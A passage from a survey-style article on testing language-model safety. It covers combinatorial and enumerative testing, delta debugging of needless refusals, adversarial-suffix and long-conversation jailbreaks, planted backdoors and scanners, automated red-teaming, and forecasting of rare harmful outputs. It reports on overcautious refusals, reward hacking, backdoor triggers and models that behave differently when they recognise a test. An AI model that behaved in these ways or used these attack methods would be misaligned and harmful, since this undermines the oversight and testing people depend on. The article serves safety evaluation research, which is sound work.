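One of its sentences is "Can you tell me what is in a drawing of a photo of a boat?" The property could be that the response names the right subject, which a program can check.

Because a picture can contain another picture, the grammar has infinitely many sentences. If size is the number of media in a sentence, there are 3 × 2^k × 2 sentences of size k, which gives 12 of size 1, 180 of size 4 or less, and 12,276 of size 10 or less. All of them make sense, and the larger ones have more layers to keep track of, so size has a meaning here that it lacks for strings of tokens. Feat or LeanCheck could list the sentences in order of size, as they do with trees.

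A template is a sentence with blanks and a list of words for each blank. If the picture in this grammar could contain only a subject, the grammar would be a template with 12 versions. Researchers can also turn an existing sentence into a template. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues) describes earlier work that treats each word as a factor and its synonyms as the values, then tests every pair of values. A sentence with three choices for each of ten words has 59,049 versions.

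In both cases the tester can test every prompt in the region, which is not true of ASTRAL's cells. But the region is tiny. For example, the picture grammar never produces the word "painting" or a misspelling of "photo".

### Chains of transformations

A tester can start with existing prompts and alter them, for example by adding misspellings or substituting words. If the transformations come from a fixed list and each has a few levels of strength, the number of possible combinations is finite.

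Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, count the combinations for three transformations with levels from 0, which leaves the input unchanged, to 5:

| Transformations applied | Combinations if order doesn't matter | Combinations if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 75 | 150 |
| 3 | 125 | 750 |
| Total | 216 | 916 |

The order of edits may well matter for text. Replacing a word with a synonym and then misspelling the result can give a different prompt from making the same edits in reverse.

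Each combination takes many model runs to test because Arif and colleagues apply it to a whole dataset and measure how often the model still answers correctly. They therefore test only combinations of one or two transformations and train a predictor on the results to estimate the rest. They need a predictor because transformations can interact. If transformations acted independently, multiplying the individual results would be enough, and a model that keeps 90, 80 and 70 percent of its answers correct under three separate transformations would keep about 50 percent (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) under all three together. The predictor's estimates of overall robustness were within 7 percent of the measured values, and the method reduced the number of model runs by 60 to 80 percent.

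Four of their five benchmarks used images rather than text. The predictor also estimates average accuracy, which a rare failure hardly changes. If one chain of three transformations occasionally led to an unsafe response, the results for shorter chains might not reveal it.

Longer chains are also more likely to produce invalid inputs, because each transformation may remove the harmful intent, as some rewordings did in Moshood and colleagues' test.

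### The order of answer options

Some prompts differ only in the order of a few items. Language models can change their answer to a multiple-choice question when the options are reordered. Four options have 24 possible orders, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues test six of them: ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA and DACB.

These six tests form a sequence covering array. For any three options, every order of those three appears in at least one test, though other options may come between them. For example, ADBC contains the order A, B, C, and CDBA contains the order C, B, A. There are 24 ways to order three of the four options, and each test contains four of them, so at least six tests are needed to cover them all.

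Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the array on GPT-3.5 Turbo with exam questions from eight subjects. They counted a question as a failure if any new order changed the model's answer. On four subjects, they also ran all 23 alternatives to the original order. The array's six orders required about a quarter as many tests as the full set. They exposed 63 of the full set's 70 failures in business ethics, and between 78 and 100 percent of its failures in each of the other three subjects.

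Some of these failures may not be caused by the order of the options, though. The researchers noticed that the model sometimes gave different answers to the same question even when the options were in the same order. Testing more orders gives its answer more chances to change at random, which could explain part of the difference between 63 and 70. The researchers suggest that covering arrays for language models should include each combination more than once, but they don't say how many times.

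### What a tested cell leaves untested

When Hughes's application passes a test on a Mac with Firefox, IPv4, an Intel processor and MySQL, the tester has tried that exact configuration. But a cell in ASTRAL, such as prompts about financial crime that use slang and cite an expert, contains countless possible prompts, and ASTRAL tries three of them.

If all three prompts get safe responses, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate in that cell is still 63 percent. Lowering the bound to 1 percent in every cell would take 299 safe responses per cell, or about 126,000 prompts in all. These bounds apply only to the kind of prompts the generator writes. Enumerating the cells spreads the tests evenly over the listed attributes, but the tester is still sampling at random within each cell.

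Ugarte and colleagues' results show how much the choice of wording matters. They ran three versions of the generator, each with the same 420 cells and three prompts per cell. Mistral, an open model, gave 368 unsafe responses instead of 267 when the generator had examples of the styles and persuasion techniques. Llama 2 gave 54 instead of 21 when the generator could also search recent news. All three versions covered every cell, so cell coverage alone would not distinguish them.

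A prompt can also fill a cell without testing the property. One of Ugarte and colleagues' examples of the question style asks how communities could better prevent cruelty to animals. A model can answer that helpfully and safely, so a safe answer is no evidence that it would refuse a harmful request about animals.

Broad values hide gaps too. Ugarte and colleagues point out that an existing safety dataset mentions fentanyl, the leading cause of drug deaths, in only one of its 839 entries on drug crime. Someone who counted categories would consider drugs well covered.

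Omitting a factor from the model causes a larger gap. ASTRAL has no factor for the earlier turns of a conversation, and language has so far only been suggested as one. Three of the invented assistant's four failure modes are in Welsh. If the factor model omits language, the generator might write only in English, and testing every cell would then find at most one of the four.

### Asking a model to list the values

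Writing out the values by hand takes time and expertise, so one alternative is to ask a language model for them. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *ASTRA* (unrelated to ASTRAL) while building a system that red-teams coding assistants. When they asked a small model to list every safety problem of an email assistant, it produced about 30 distinct problems. Asking for more produced mostly rewordings, such as three versions of the complaint that emails were unencrypted, and problems unrelated to email.

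They got much further by dividing up the question:

1. Ask the model for different aspects of the subject, such as privacy, types of business and the actions a user can take. For the email assistant, this gave about 20 aspects.
2. Ask for safety problems within each aspect separately.
3. Have a second model check each new item, and keep it only if it is relevant and differs in meaning from everything already on the list.

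This procedure produced about 260 distinct problems, nearly nine times as many as the first list of 30. Xu and colleagues call it exhaustive enumeration, but nobody knows how many problems there are. The first list might also have looked complete to someone who stopped when the model began to repeat itself. The longer list shows that a model can start repeating itself before it has listed every problem.

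Some factors have already been catalogued. The Common Weakness Enumeration lists nearly 1,000 types of software vulnerability, and a tester could go through them all. But vulnerability type is just one of six factors that Xu and colleagues use for secure coding, along with others such as the type of task and the features of the programming language. If the other five had only ten values each, there would be about 100 million combinations. Instead of testing every combination, Xu and colleagues enumerate the values of each factor, group similar ones together, and sample combinations at random, beginning with 3,000 prompts drawn uniformly from the factor model.

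They also chose the factors by hand, based on their experience of what tends to make coding assistants fail. When they asked language models to list the broad categories within each factor, the models often produced too many or too few, and sometimes left out critical ones. If a broad category is missing, everything under it is missing too, however thoroughly the tester enumerates the rest.

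## Do unsafe behaviours have small triggers?

Testers can list every token in a vocabulary, every cell of a small factor model or every sentence of a small grammar, but doing so is worthwhile only if these small sets contain failures. In software, the small-scope hypothesis gives testers a reason to expect that they will, and experiments with injected bugs largely support it. Whether the hypothesis holds for language models depends on what "small" means.

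### Three versions of the hypothesis

| Version | Claim | A region to enumerate | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few tokens | Some very short prompt triggers the failure | Every two-token prompt, with Llama 2's vocabulary | 1 billion |
| Few edits | A prompt that the model handles safely fails after one or two small changes | Every replacement of one token in a 20-token prompt | 640,000 |
| Few factors | Two or three attributes together trigger the failure, whatever else the prompt contains | Every pair of values in ASTRAL's three factors | 84 cells |

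Enumerating small cases is useful only if one of these versions holds and the triggers are small enough to list. Replacing two tokens instead of one in the 20-token prompt already gives about 195 billion variants.

A failure can have a small trigger in one sense but not in others. Suppose a model refuses a request when it appears alone but grants it after 100,000 tokens of unrelated text. No short prompt triggers this failure, and adding 100,000 tokens is not a small edit. But the failure depends on only two factors, the request and the length of the context, so a factor model that includes length could reveal it.

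### Delta debugging, step by step

A tester can look for small triggers by taking a prompt that already triggers unsafe behaviour and deleting as much of it as possible while the behaviour persists. Delta debugging, a form of shrinking that Zeller and Hildebrandt developed for software, deletes large blocks first and smaller ones later.

Suppose that a model needlessly refuses to answer "How do I kill a stuck Python process?", an ordinary question about stopping a program. Suppose also that it refuses any text containing both "kill" and "process". The procedure goes like this:

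1. Split the prompt into two blocks, delete each in turn and send the model what remains.
2. If the model still refuses, keep the shorter prompt and split it into one block fewer than before, but never fewer than two.
3. If every deletion ends the refusal, split the prompt into twice as many blocks, up to one block per word.
4. Stop when the blocks are single words and deleting any of them ends the refusal.

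| Test | Deleted | Remaining | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How do I kill | a stuck Python process | Answer |
| 2 | a stuck Python process | How do I kill | Answer |
| 3 | How do | I kill a stuck Python process | Refusal, so keep |
| 4 | I kill | a stuck Python process | Answer |
| 5 | a stuck | I kill Python process | Refusal, so keep |
| 6 | I kill | Python process | Answer |
| 7 | Python process | I kill | Answer |
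| 8 | I | kill Python process | Refusal, so keep |
| 9 | kill | Python process | Answer |
| 10 | Python | kill process | Refusal, so keep |
| 11 | kill | process | Answer |
| 12 | process | kill | Answer |

Twelve tests reduce the eight-word prompt to "kill process", while trying every selection of its words would take 255. The result is 1-minimal, meaning that deleting either word ends the refusal. It may not be the shortest trigger, because the procedure may have deleted a block that contained a shorter one.

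### Fragments that set off needless refusals

In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to six models, including GPT-5. They set the temperature to zero and detected refusals with a small judge model, which agreed with human reviewers on 394 of 400 responses. The search took about 11 queries for prompts averaging eight words and 18 queries for prompts averaging 18 words.

The fragments it found were short. The examples Zhou and colleagues print are one to four words long, such as "create misleading" and "convincing hoaxes". In one case much like the example above, "kill" alone was enough.

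However, a fragment that triggers a refusal by itself often doesn't in a new sentence. Zhou and colleagues had another model write harmless prompts around the fragments and sent them to Qwen3-30B, which refused 30 percent of the prompts with one fragment, 38 percent of those with two and 31 percent of those with three. The surrounding words evidently matter a good deal. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also refuse a bare fragment for a different reason than it refused the full prompt.

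Their repair experiment is better evidence that small changes matter. They replaced only the fragment in each refused prompt with neutral wording, such as "terminate" for "kill". On average, this ended 86 percent of the refusals in the benchmark with shorter prompts and 52 percent in the one with longer prompts. Many of the longer prompts probably contained a second fragment that was enough to cause a refusal.

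The short fragments that trigger needless refusals in *DDOR* are weak evidence that harmful compliance has equally short triggers. One alarming word can cause a needless refusal, but to cause harmful compliance, a prompt has to ask for something harmful and also get past the model's training to refuse. Deleting words from such a prompt soon removes the harmful request, leaving nothing the model ought to refuse.

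### How much of a prompt a behaviour needs

Delta debugging also works on behaviour unrelated to refusals. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) started with a 1,749-character few-shot prompt, which used worked examples to teach models to turn programming requests into logical formulas. They shortened it separately for six models at two temperatures, and kept a deletion only if the model still gave the right formulas for two test cases, twice in a row.

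On average, 65 percent of a prompt's characters could be deleted, with a range from 38 to 87 percent. Larger models generally needed less of the prompt. The shortest version, for Llama 3.3 70B, had about 29 tokens, a small part of the original. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more than 10^130 prompts of that length, so listing prompts from the shortest upwards would never reach it, although deleting text from a working prompt can.

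The shortened prompts were also partly specific to the model. At temperature zero, Alfageeh and colleagues gave each model the other five models' versions. Eight of the 30 pairings produced no usable output, and the other 22 reproduced the expected formulas with 78 percent accuracy on average. A list of short triggers found on one model may therefore miss triggers that work on another.

Reducing a prompt is also harder when the model's responses vary. Alfageeh and colleagues rejected any version that worked once and then failed when repeated. For a rare unsafe behaviour, this rule would reject nearly every version, because even the original prompt would usually fail to produce the behaviour again.

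*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) reports a similar degree of reduction for an unwanted behaviour. Its prompts led models to score well by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In every setting, the researchers could cut the prompts to less than half their length and keep at least 95 percent of the reward.

All these studies started from prompts that already produced the behaviour. They can show that known triggers contain unnecessary text, but they exclude failures that nobody has found, which may well have larger triggers.

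### Training on short attacks

Some attackers make a model comply with a harmful request by appending a string of tokens called an adversarial suffix. Developers can train a model to refuse such requests, but finding long suffixes to train on takes a lot of computing time. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that training on suffixes of length about √M is enough to defend against suffixes of length about M. This result concerns training, so it doesn't by itself show that testers can ignore long inputs.

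Their proof concerns a much simpler system, a linear transformer with one layer. Each prompt contains N examples of a linear rule, each pairing an input x with an output y, followed by a new x. The model has to predict the matching y. An attacker adds more examples and shifts each of their inputs by a limited amount to make the prediction as wrong as possible.

If training used M_train altered examples and the attack uses M_test, the model's expected squared error is at most on the order of

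d + d²/N + N² × M_test² / M_train⁴

where d is the number of coordinates in x. Suppose that the attack becomes four times as long. M_test² is then 16 times as large, but doubling M_train makes M_train⁴ 16 times as large too, and the bound stays the same. The formula describes how the two lengths have to grow together. It does not mean that training on 11-token suffixes is enough to stop 120-token ones, and it assumes that the suffix is not much longer than the rest of the prompt.

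Fu and colleagues then trained five real models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120. When the attack used the same search method as the training, its success rate rose clearly with √M_test / M_train on all five models. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered the success of attacks up to 120 tokens long by at least 30 percent in every experiment. The relationship was weak or absent on some models when the attack used a search method not used in training, in many cases because training had already brought the success rate close to zero. Longer training suffixes hardly helped against one attack that does not use suffixes.

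A set of short tests is still incomplete. Training on short suffixes changes the model in a way that carries over to longer ones, but testing does not change the model. The experiments also suggest that short tests can mislead, since attacks succeeded more often when their suffixes were long relative to those used in training. A model could therefore withstand every short suffix a tester tries and still fail against a longer one. Fu and colleagues also searched for damaging suffixes instead of enumerating them.

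### Long contexts and long conversations

Short tests can also mislead when the extra text is harmless. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents (models that use tools) harmful tasks along with up to 200,000 tokens of padding, such as random tokens or fiction. With padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 percent to about 40 percent, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 percent to either 40 or 10 percent (the paper gives both figures). GPT-5 refused at a high rate at every length tested.

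At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so fewer refusals didn't necessarily mean more harm. The results still show that refusal rates can rise or fall as prompts get longer, so rates measured on short prompts may not hold on long ones.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) used both enumeration and sampling. A second copy of the model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful request. At every turn, the assistant or the user wrote two alternative messages, and the conversation continued from both. Salmani and Lewis tested all 2,048 conversations that this produced after 11 turns. The full tree would have had about 2.5 × 10^30 conversations after 101 turns, so they sampled single conversations instead.

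Each cell shows the share of responses that a judge model labelled safe, first for a request for specialised medical advice and then for a request about weapons.

| Model | 1st response | 6th response, full tree | 51st response, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90%, 100% | 46%, 55% | 28%, 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100%, 100% | 43%, 61% | 22%, 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 85%, 100% | 38%, 52% | 15%, 36% |

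The full tree covers every branch that the models generated, but not every message they could have generated. Salmani and Lewis used only two requests and one judge. They point out that the number of turns, the repeated requests and the assistant's earlier concessions all increased together, so length may not have caused the decline.

Much of the decline in safety can happen early in a conversation. In *TAF-MED* (2026), 4,000 simulated users told various models that they intended to treat themselves. Unsafe guidance rose from 26 percent of first responses to 63 percent of second responses, then fell to 53 percent of third responses. In *MUSE* (2026), attacks that eventually succeeded did so after about four to seven turns on average. Even conversations this short are hard to list exhaustively. With only ten candidate messages per turn, seven turns allow ten million conversations, before counting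 variation in the model's replies.

OpenAI acknowledges the same weakness in ChatGPT, writing in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI later reported over 95 percent reliability in longer, more challenging conversations after an update. Training may therefore be able to correct most of this decline.

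### Planted triggers

Someone with access to a model's training data can plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. Some backdoors are easier to set off than their designers intended, so they may be less hard to find by enumeration than they sound. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to respond to a five-token trigger, then tried random selections of those five tokens. In Gemma 3 270M, a single one of these tokens set off the behaviour about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words also worked as triggers and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered.

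Scanning every token could plausibly expose the backdoor in the smallest of these models, but trying every three-token string to find a backdoor that needs all three tokens would take far too long. Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid such a search by prompting the model to reproduce text from its poisoned training data and looking for the trigger there. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), their scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, computes a statistic from the weights without running the model. This statistic ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. A tester who has the weights can therefore do much better than try inputs one by one.

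It is also hard to find planted triggers by random sampling. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was any message that expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of the 512 texts the researchers sampled from the model, one was about Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the behaviour.

### How well each version holds up

The hypothesis that triggers are only a few tokens long holds for glitch tokens, some needless refusals and carelessly planted backdoors. It has the least support for harmful compliance, the case that matters most, because the request alone is usually too long for anyone to enumerate every sequence of that length.

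The few-edits version is better supported. The repair of glitch tokens showed that a difference that leaves the text unchanged can determine whether a model complies. But the tester needs a suitable prompt to start from, and very few of the rewordings in Moshood and colleagues' test led to a real failure.

The few-factors version is the most promising, although much of its support is indirect. Arif and colleagues describe it as an assumption behind combinatorial testing. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, a study of needless refusals when a prompt tells the model to adopt a persona. They varied the persona, the task, the wording and the model, and sampled combinations because there were too many to test them all. Qwen 1.5 32B refused 17 percent of requests to rate how offensive a text was when the prompt included a persona,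 and none when it did not. On a logic task, it refused only 0.15 percent of requests even with a persona. The refusals therefore depended mainly on a combination of two factors, the persona and a sensitive task. However, these are averages over common refusals, and rare harmful compliance could need more factors.

Conversation length also fits this version, if the tester thinks to include it as a factor. The number of factors that a failure needs also depends on how the tester defines them. *M³-Test* (2026) gives the example of altered images and text. If all the altered images are values of one factor and all the altered texts are values of another, covering all pairs means testing every image with every text. Treating the type and strength of each alteration as separate factors allows fewer tests, but with a weaker guarantee.

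Some failures are not triggered by any small case, so enumerating small cases cannot find them, whatever the budget. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that depends only on the length of the input, and a detection method missed it when the test inputs were too short. According to *Lethe* (2025), other backdoors require several triggers at once, or respond to a topic or style rather than fixed words. A tester could find these with a factor model, but only if it included the right factors. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) defines a backdoor that is even harder to find, in which the model behaves normally unless a message hidden in the prompt meets a secret condition. If only long prompts can carry such a message, testing every short prompt will not reveal the backdoor.

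Even without a backdoor, unsafe behaviour can depend on a whole conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* notes that each message may seem harmless while the pattern across a long conversation is worrying, so tests of single messages can't detect the failure. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions a backdoor triggered by fine-tuning the model, so no list of prompts can contain the trigger.

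## How well does random sampling measure rare failures?

Random sampling can produce prompts of any length, including ones far too long to enumerate. Testers may draw the prompts from user logs, have a language model write attacks, or combine listed elements at random. Each source can give a different failure rate for the same model.

### Where random prompts come from

None of these sources is uniform over all possible prompts, and a uniform sample would be useless. If every prompt of up to 20 Llama 2 tokens were equally likely, practically all the sampled prompts would be gibberish, and 99.997 percent would be exactly 20 tokens long.

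To see how the source affects the failure rate, suppose that a model fails on one in ten requests framed as role-play and never fails on anything else. The shares in this table are invented:

| Source of prompts | Share framed as role-play | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| User logs | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A language model told to write attacks | 1 in 5 | 1 in 50 |
| A factor model with six equally likely styles | 1 in 6 | 1 in 60 |

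All three rates are correct, but only the first predicts how often ordinary users will see a failure. The second depends on which attacks the attacking model tends to write, and the third depends on how many styles the tester listed. Adding six more styles would halve the third rate without making the tested model safer.

In tests at OpenAI, Williams and colleagues tried to predict whether various kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common with a new model. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time using random samples of earlier traffic, but only 54 percent of the time, little better than chance, using prompts chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before.

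Even estimates based on samples from logs can be far off. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use the browser tool as a calculator while appearing to search the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live service, rather than to the prompts. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue worked about as well as their method.

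Artificial prompts may also change how a model behaves. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its failure rate will be lower on artificial prompts than in real use.

People without access to private logs can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private logs.

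### Model-written attacks cluster

A language model can write any number of attacks, but many will be variations on a few ideas. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a model trained to red-team often learned a fairly small set of tactics, even when it scored well on traditional measures of diversity.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tracked this narrowing during training. An attacker model wrote attacks and earned a reward for each one that worked, while a defender model learned to refuse those attacks. Tava repeated the experiment three times, with 24 updates to the attacker each time, and measured the attacker's success against the original, untrained defender.

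| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the first attempt | 0–4% | 58–85% |
| Spread among attacks on the same request | 1 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Successes that used a fictional or hypothetical framing | 0 of 20 | 63% |

The spread is the average distance between attacks in a numerical representation of their meaning. Some of its decline may come from the attacks growing longer, since longer texts tend to score as more alike. Comparing attacks of similar length reduces the decline from 37–39 percent to 28–32 percent. Tava's experiment doesn't identify the cause of the decline. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), investigates six possible causes, including the judge's scoring and the diversity measure.

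Other attackers show the same tendency. *AutoPI* cites one that drew about 80 percent of its examples from two of its seven strategies. It also cites a comparison of two searches. The one that refined known attacks had a success rate of 45.5 percent and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the one that looked for new attacks had a success rate of 40 percent and found 81. *RedTopic* (2025) finds that existing methods with higher success rates cover fewer topics.

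A set of prompts can score high on diversity even when it covers categories of harm unevenly. *Active Attacks* (2025) describes prompts that were far apart by the usual measure of distance but concentrated on certain categories.

Developers can partly counteract clustering. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes OpenAI's automated red-teamer, reports novel and diverse attacks, but *AutoPI* reports that the system collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a reward for attacks unlike earlier ones slightly lowered success on familiar tasks but raised it on unfamiliar ones. With some settings, the same reward made training collapse.

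*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between finding many successful attacks, varying their topics and keeping them similar to real users' prompts. It suggests prioritizing successful attacks when looking for risks, and realistic prompts when estimating failure rates for a live product.

Clustering can make testing look more complete than it is, because the Good-Turing estimate applies only to the generator that produced the samples. If a generator uses some technique in one prompt out of 10,000, a run of 1,000 prompts will miss that technique about 90 percent of the time. *AutoPI* cites a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general attacker in 60 percent of scenarios after 150 attempts, but only 36 percent when the attacker was restricted to one technique, so the general attacker evidently hadn't exhausted that technique.

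The failure rate is also hard to interpret if the attacker is still learning. In Tava's experiment, the share of training attacks that succeeded typically rose from about 4 percent in the first three updates to 40 percent in the last three, so an average over the whole run would not describe the attacker at any particular stage.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test that produces no failures can still show which prompts came closest to causing one. Jones and colleagues use these near misses to forecast failures in a much larger deployment.

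One method is to measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled response to it shows the failure, and look at how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, which roughly approximates the highest value among n prompts. With 1,000 test prompts, a tester can estimate Q(100) directly and Q(1,000) less reliably, but has to extrapolate to get Q(100,000).

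The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate hundred-year floods from shorter records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation probabilities follow the one called the Gumbel pattern, and proceed as follows:

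1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. Among 1,000 prompts, the highest represents roughly 1 prompt in 1,000, the second highest 2 in 1,000, and so on.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the point where the share is 1/n, and convert the score there back into a probability.

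The result is

−ln Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Since a is negative, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In this invented example, it halves:

| Number of prompts, n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | Forecast |

If the tester sampled one response to each of the 1,000 test prompts, they might well see no failures. But according to the forecast, the worst of 100,000 prompts would fail more than one time in three.

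Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because that takes much less computation than sampling many responses. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against sets up to 1,000 times larger. They also tested whether system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, would lead it to choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions.

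The baseline in this table fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Average error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, harmful instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, harmful instructions | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
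| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned action | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The method was usually fairly accurate but sometimes badly wrong. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, yet 72 percent of its forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten. The other 28 percent must therefore have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline.

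In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each prompt. In three cases out of four, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50 percent.

The method assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data, that the test set includes the kinds of prompts that cause the worst failures, and that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts. Any of these assumptions could fail, and adversaries who adapt to the model would violate the last one. Since only ten scores determine the line, a different random test set may also give a noticeably different forecast.

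### Later tests of the forecasts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real prompts that WildChat marks as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. The second set was only about eight times as large as the first, so even short extrapolations can fail.

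Forecast error has several sources. Chance variation in the highest scores usually makes forecasts a little too high, which fits the finding that the original forecasts underestimated the risk only 34 percent of the time. If the true trend curves, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If the sample misses a rare but dangerous kind of prompt, the forecast is too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which a model has to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts. A random set of 44 test prompts would contain none of these attacks about 87 percent of the time, while a set of 891 deployment prompts would contain at least one about 94 percent of the time. The tester can't learn from the ordinary prompts how well the optimised ones will work.

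Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest scores follow a straight line. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. They warn that a model trained this way could learn to score well without becoming safer, so they recommend checking it with measures not used in training.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies extreme value theory to 309 harmful requests, each with 25 paraphrases, and reports that the risks of some prompts can be used to model those of others. This test was easier because the deployment set was only a little over twice as large as the test set, and because the random split probably put paraphrases of most requests in both sets.

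### Oversampling likely failures

Another approach is to search deliberately for failures and then correct for having done so. This is called importance sampling. Suppose that one kind of prompt makes up 1 in 100,000 user messages, but a tester makes it half of a 1,000-prompt test. Each of these prompts is 50,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure counts as only 1/50,000 of a failure. If 50 of the 500 prompts fail, the estimate is

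50 × (1/50,000) / 1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

Ordinary sampling would need about a million prompts to find one such failure. If users send prompt x with probability P(x) and the tester draws it with probability R(x), each failure gets the weight P(x)/R(x).

In the earlier study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared this approach with extrapolation from a model's internal values. They used very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and drew each input token independently from a list, such as common English words. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token next.

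The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities of its output tokens, then selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method had to estimate these probabilities from about 65,000 runs. If a token has a probability of one in a million, 65,000 random inputs have only about a 6 percent chance of producing it even once.

Wu and Hilton tried two kinds of importance sampling. One raises the probability of input tokens that make the target output more likely, treating each position separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can exploit combinations of tokens.

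They also tried two kinds of extrapolation. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and chooses the token with the highest one. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit, and estimates how often the gap would close. The other method divides the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,000 real samples into over four billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts vary independently.

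| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation, bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation, recombined activity | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

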